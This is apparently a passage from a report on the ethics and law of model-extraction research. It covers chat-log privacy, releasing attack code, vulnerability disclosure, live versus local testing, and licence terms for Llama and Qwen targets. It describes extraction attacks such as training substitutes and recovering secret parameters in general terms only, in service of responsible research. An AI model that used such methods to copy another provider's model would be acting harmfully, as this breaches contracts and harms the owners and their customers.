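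Detection research can also make the data more revealing. Khilar groups WildChat conversations by internet address. This doesn't name anyone, because the dataset contains only scrambled addresses, but it puts one person's questions about work, health and family side by side. A researcher who needs only traffic statistics can store embeddings instead of text, publish results for whole windows and leave out examples from individual accounts.

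Sending logged conversations to a commercial service gives another company the personal details in them, something the original users may not have expected. If researchers send the conversations to their own model instead, the text stays in the laboratory.

Providers have much better data, but their contracts limit who can see it. OpenAI can use business customers' queries and answers to enforce its policies and prevent abuse, which covers running a detector. But it must treat this data as confidential, and Anthropic makes a similar promise, so neither could simply hand a month of business traffic to a university.

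Researchers could instead send the detector to the provider, which would run it on its own logs and return only the number of alarms. This would give outsiders their first good estimate of the false positive rate on real traffic without showing them any conversations. They would have to trust the provider's counts or agree on an auditor who could check them.

### Releasing code and telling the provider

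Oliynyk and colleagues recommend publishing attack code but acknowledge that it may help malicious users. The risk depends on the code. A program that trains a substitute model on recorded answers adds little to standard training software, and the companies accused of large extraction campaigns clearly didn't need help from academic researchers. A working script that recovers secret parameters from a named service is more dangerous, at least until the provider changes the interface.

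The benchmark's researchers warn that their public code doesn't authorize anyone to extract a model and that users should follow licences, terms and the law. Such a warning may help protect the researchers, but it doesn't stop anyone from misusing the code. Withholding the part that connects to a particular service would do more to prevent misuse, and other laboratories could still repeat the experiment on a local target.

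If a model is particularly easy to steal, Oliynyk and colleagues recommend following established practices for disclosing vulnerabilities, and they point to guidance from OWASP, a software security non-profit. In the usual procedure, researchers report a flaw privately, give the company time to fix it and then publish.

That procedure suits some extraction attacks better than others. OpenAI and Google could change their APIs in response to Carlini and colleagues' report, but no provider can stop a model's answers from containing information about the model. If an attack trains a substitute model on ordinary answers, waiting longer to publish protects no one, although an early report still lets the provider look for the method in its logs.

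Since 2025, USENIX Security, one of the main conferences in the field, has required researchers to discuss the ethics of their work in every paper, state which code and data they will share, and justify withholding any. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has a checklist that covers ethical review of research on people, the licences of datasets and models, and safeguards for releases with a high risk of misuse. Conferences enforce these rules mainly through reviewers, who see a paper only after the experiment is over. A university's ethics board can intervene earlier, but it may consider an API experiment without human subjects outside its remit.

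### The disagreement over live tests

Oliynyk and colleagues begin with the arguments against testing live systems. Stealing a model for research may still destroy its owner's intellectual property. The target is hidden and can change during the experiment, and query limits may rule out some attacks or force researchers to change the threat model they set out to test. Some results can't be measured, such as how many queries an attack needs per parameter of the target, because nobody outside the company knows the number of parameters.

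They nevertheless "highly recommend" testing new attacks on real services, because real extractors face those conditions and defenders need to know how dangerous an attack is under them. They add that the setup should not change during the test, which an outsider can rarely guarantee. Some providers sell dated versions of their models, but the software around a model can change without a new date.

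The benchmark's researchers, by contrast, attacked only open-weight models in a controlled environment. They avoided commercial services partly because extraction research can help attackers as well as defenders. Their results therefore contain no evidence about those services' hidden processing, account checks or enforcement.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because they suit different questions. Researchers comparing how well two attacks copy a model need a fixed target whose accuracy they know, and a live service would only add noise. But they can't learn whether a particular interface reveals secret parameters without testing that interface. Without the live test by Carlini and colleagues, providers might have left the weakness in place for longer.

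The general recommendation to try every new attack on a live service is harder to defend. One run against a changing endpoint shows only whether the attack worked there on that day, and dozens of laboratories would have to break the same contracts to get such results. A live test is easier to justify if a local experiment has already worked, the remaining question concerns something only the real service has, and the provider has agreed. Requiring agreement is a problem, however, because a company with weak defences has the most reason to refuse. If it does refuse, the public benefit of testing anyway would have to be large and specific to outweigh the legal risk and the harm to others.

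### Three kinds of target

The choice of target determines most of the legal work.

| | One's own model on one's own machine | One's own model on a rented platform | Another company's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission needed | none for the queries | the platform's terms must allow the test | the provider's consent |
| Main legal risk | licences of models and data | breach of the platform's terms | contract, then computer misuse and trade secrets |
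| People who could suffer | those in the chat logs | also the platform's other customers | the owner and all its customers |
| What it adds | a known, fixed target | real prices, delays and hidden processing | the provider's actual model and defences |

A local model raises no question of unauthorized access, but its licence can still set conditions on training other models on its outputs. The benchmark's attack experiments used Llama 3.3, whose licence allows such training but requires anyone who distributes the resulting model to put "Llama" at the beginning of its name. The defence experiments used the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, whose licence requires a published model trained on its outputs to carry a notice such as "Built with Qwen."

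Both licences would therefore allow the experiment and affect only the release of the substitutes. The older licences for Llama 2 and the original Llama 3 were stricter. They prohibited using outputs to improve any other large language model, so the same experiment on one of those targets could have breached its licence even on the researchers' own computer. Datasets have conditions too. ImageNet is available only for non-commercial research and education, which matters to a company that wants to repeat Knockoff Nets.

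A rented platform falls between the other two cases. If researchers rent a bare server and load their own model, they are nearly as free as on their own machines, apart from the host's rules on heavy traffic and security tests. If they upload data and the platform trains the model, as Amazon and BigML did for Tramèr and colleagues, the extraction may also reveal data-processing methods that belong to the platform.

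Using a fine-tuned version of a provider's language model as the target brings the work closer to attacking another company's product. The researchers own the examples they uploaded, but most of the model's abilities come from the provider's original training, and a substitute would copy those too. OpenAI allows customers to use outputs to fine-tune models through its own service but still bans extracting the resulting models, so researchers who want to use one as a target should ask permission first.
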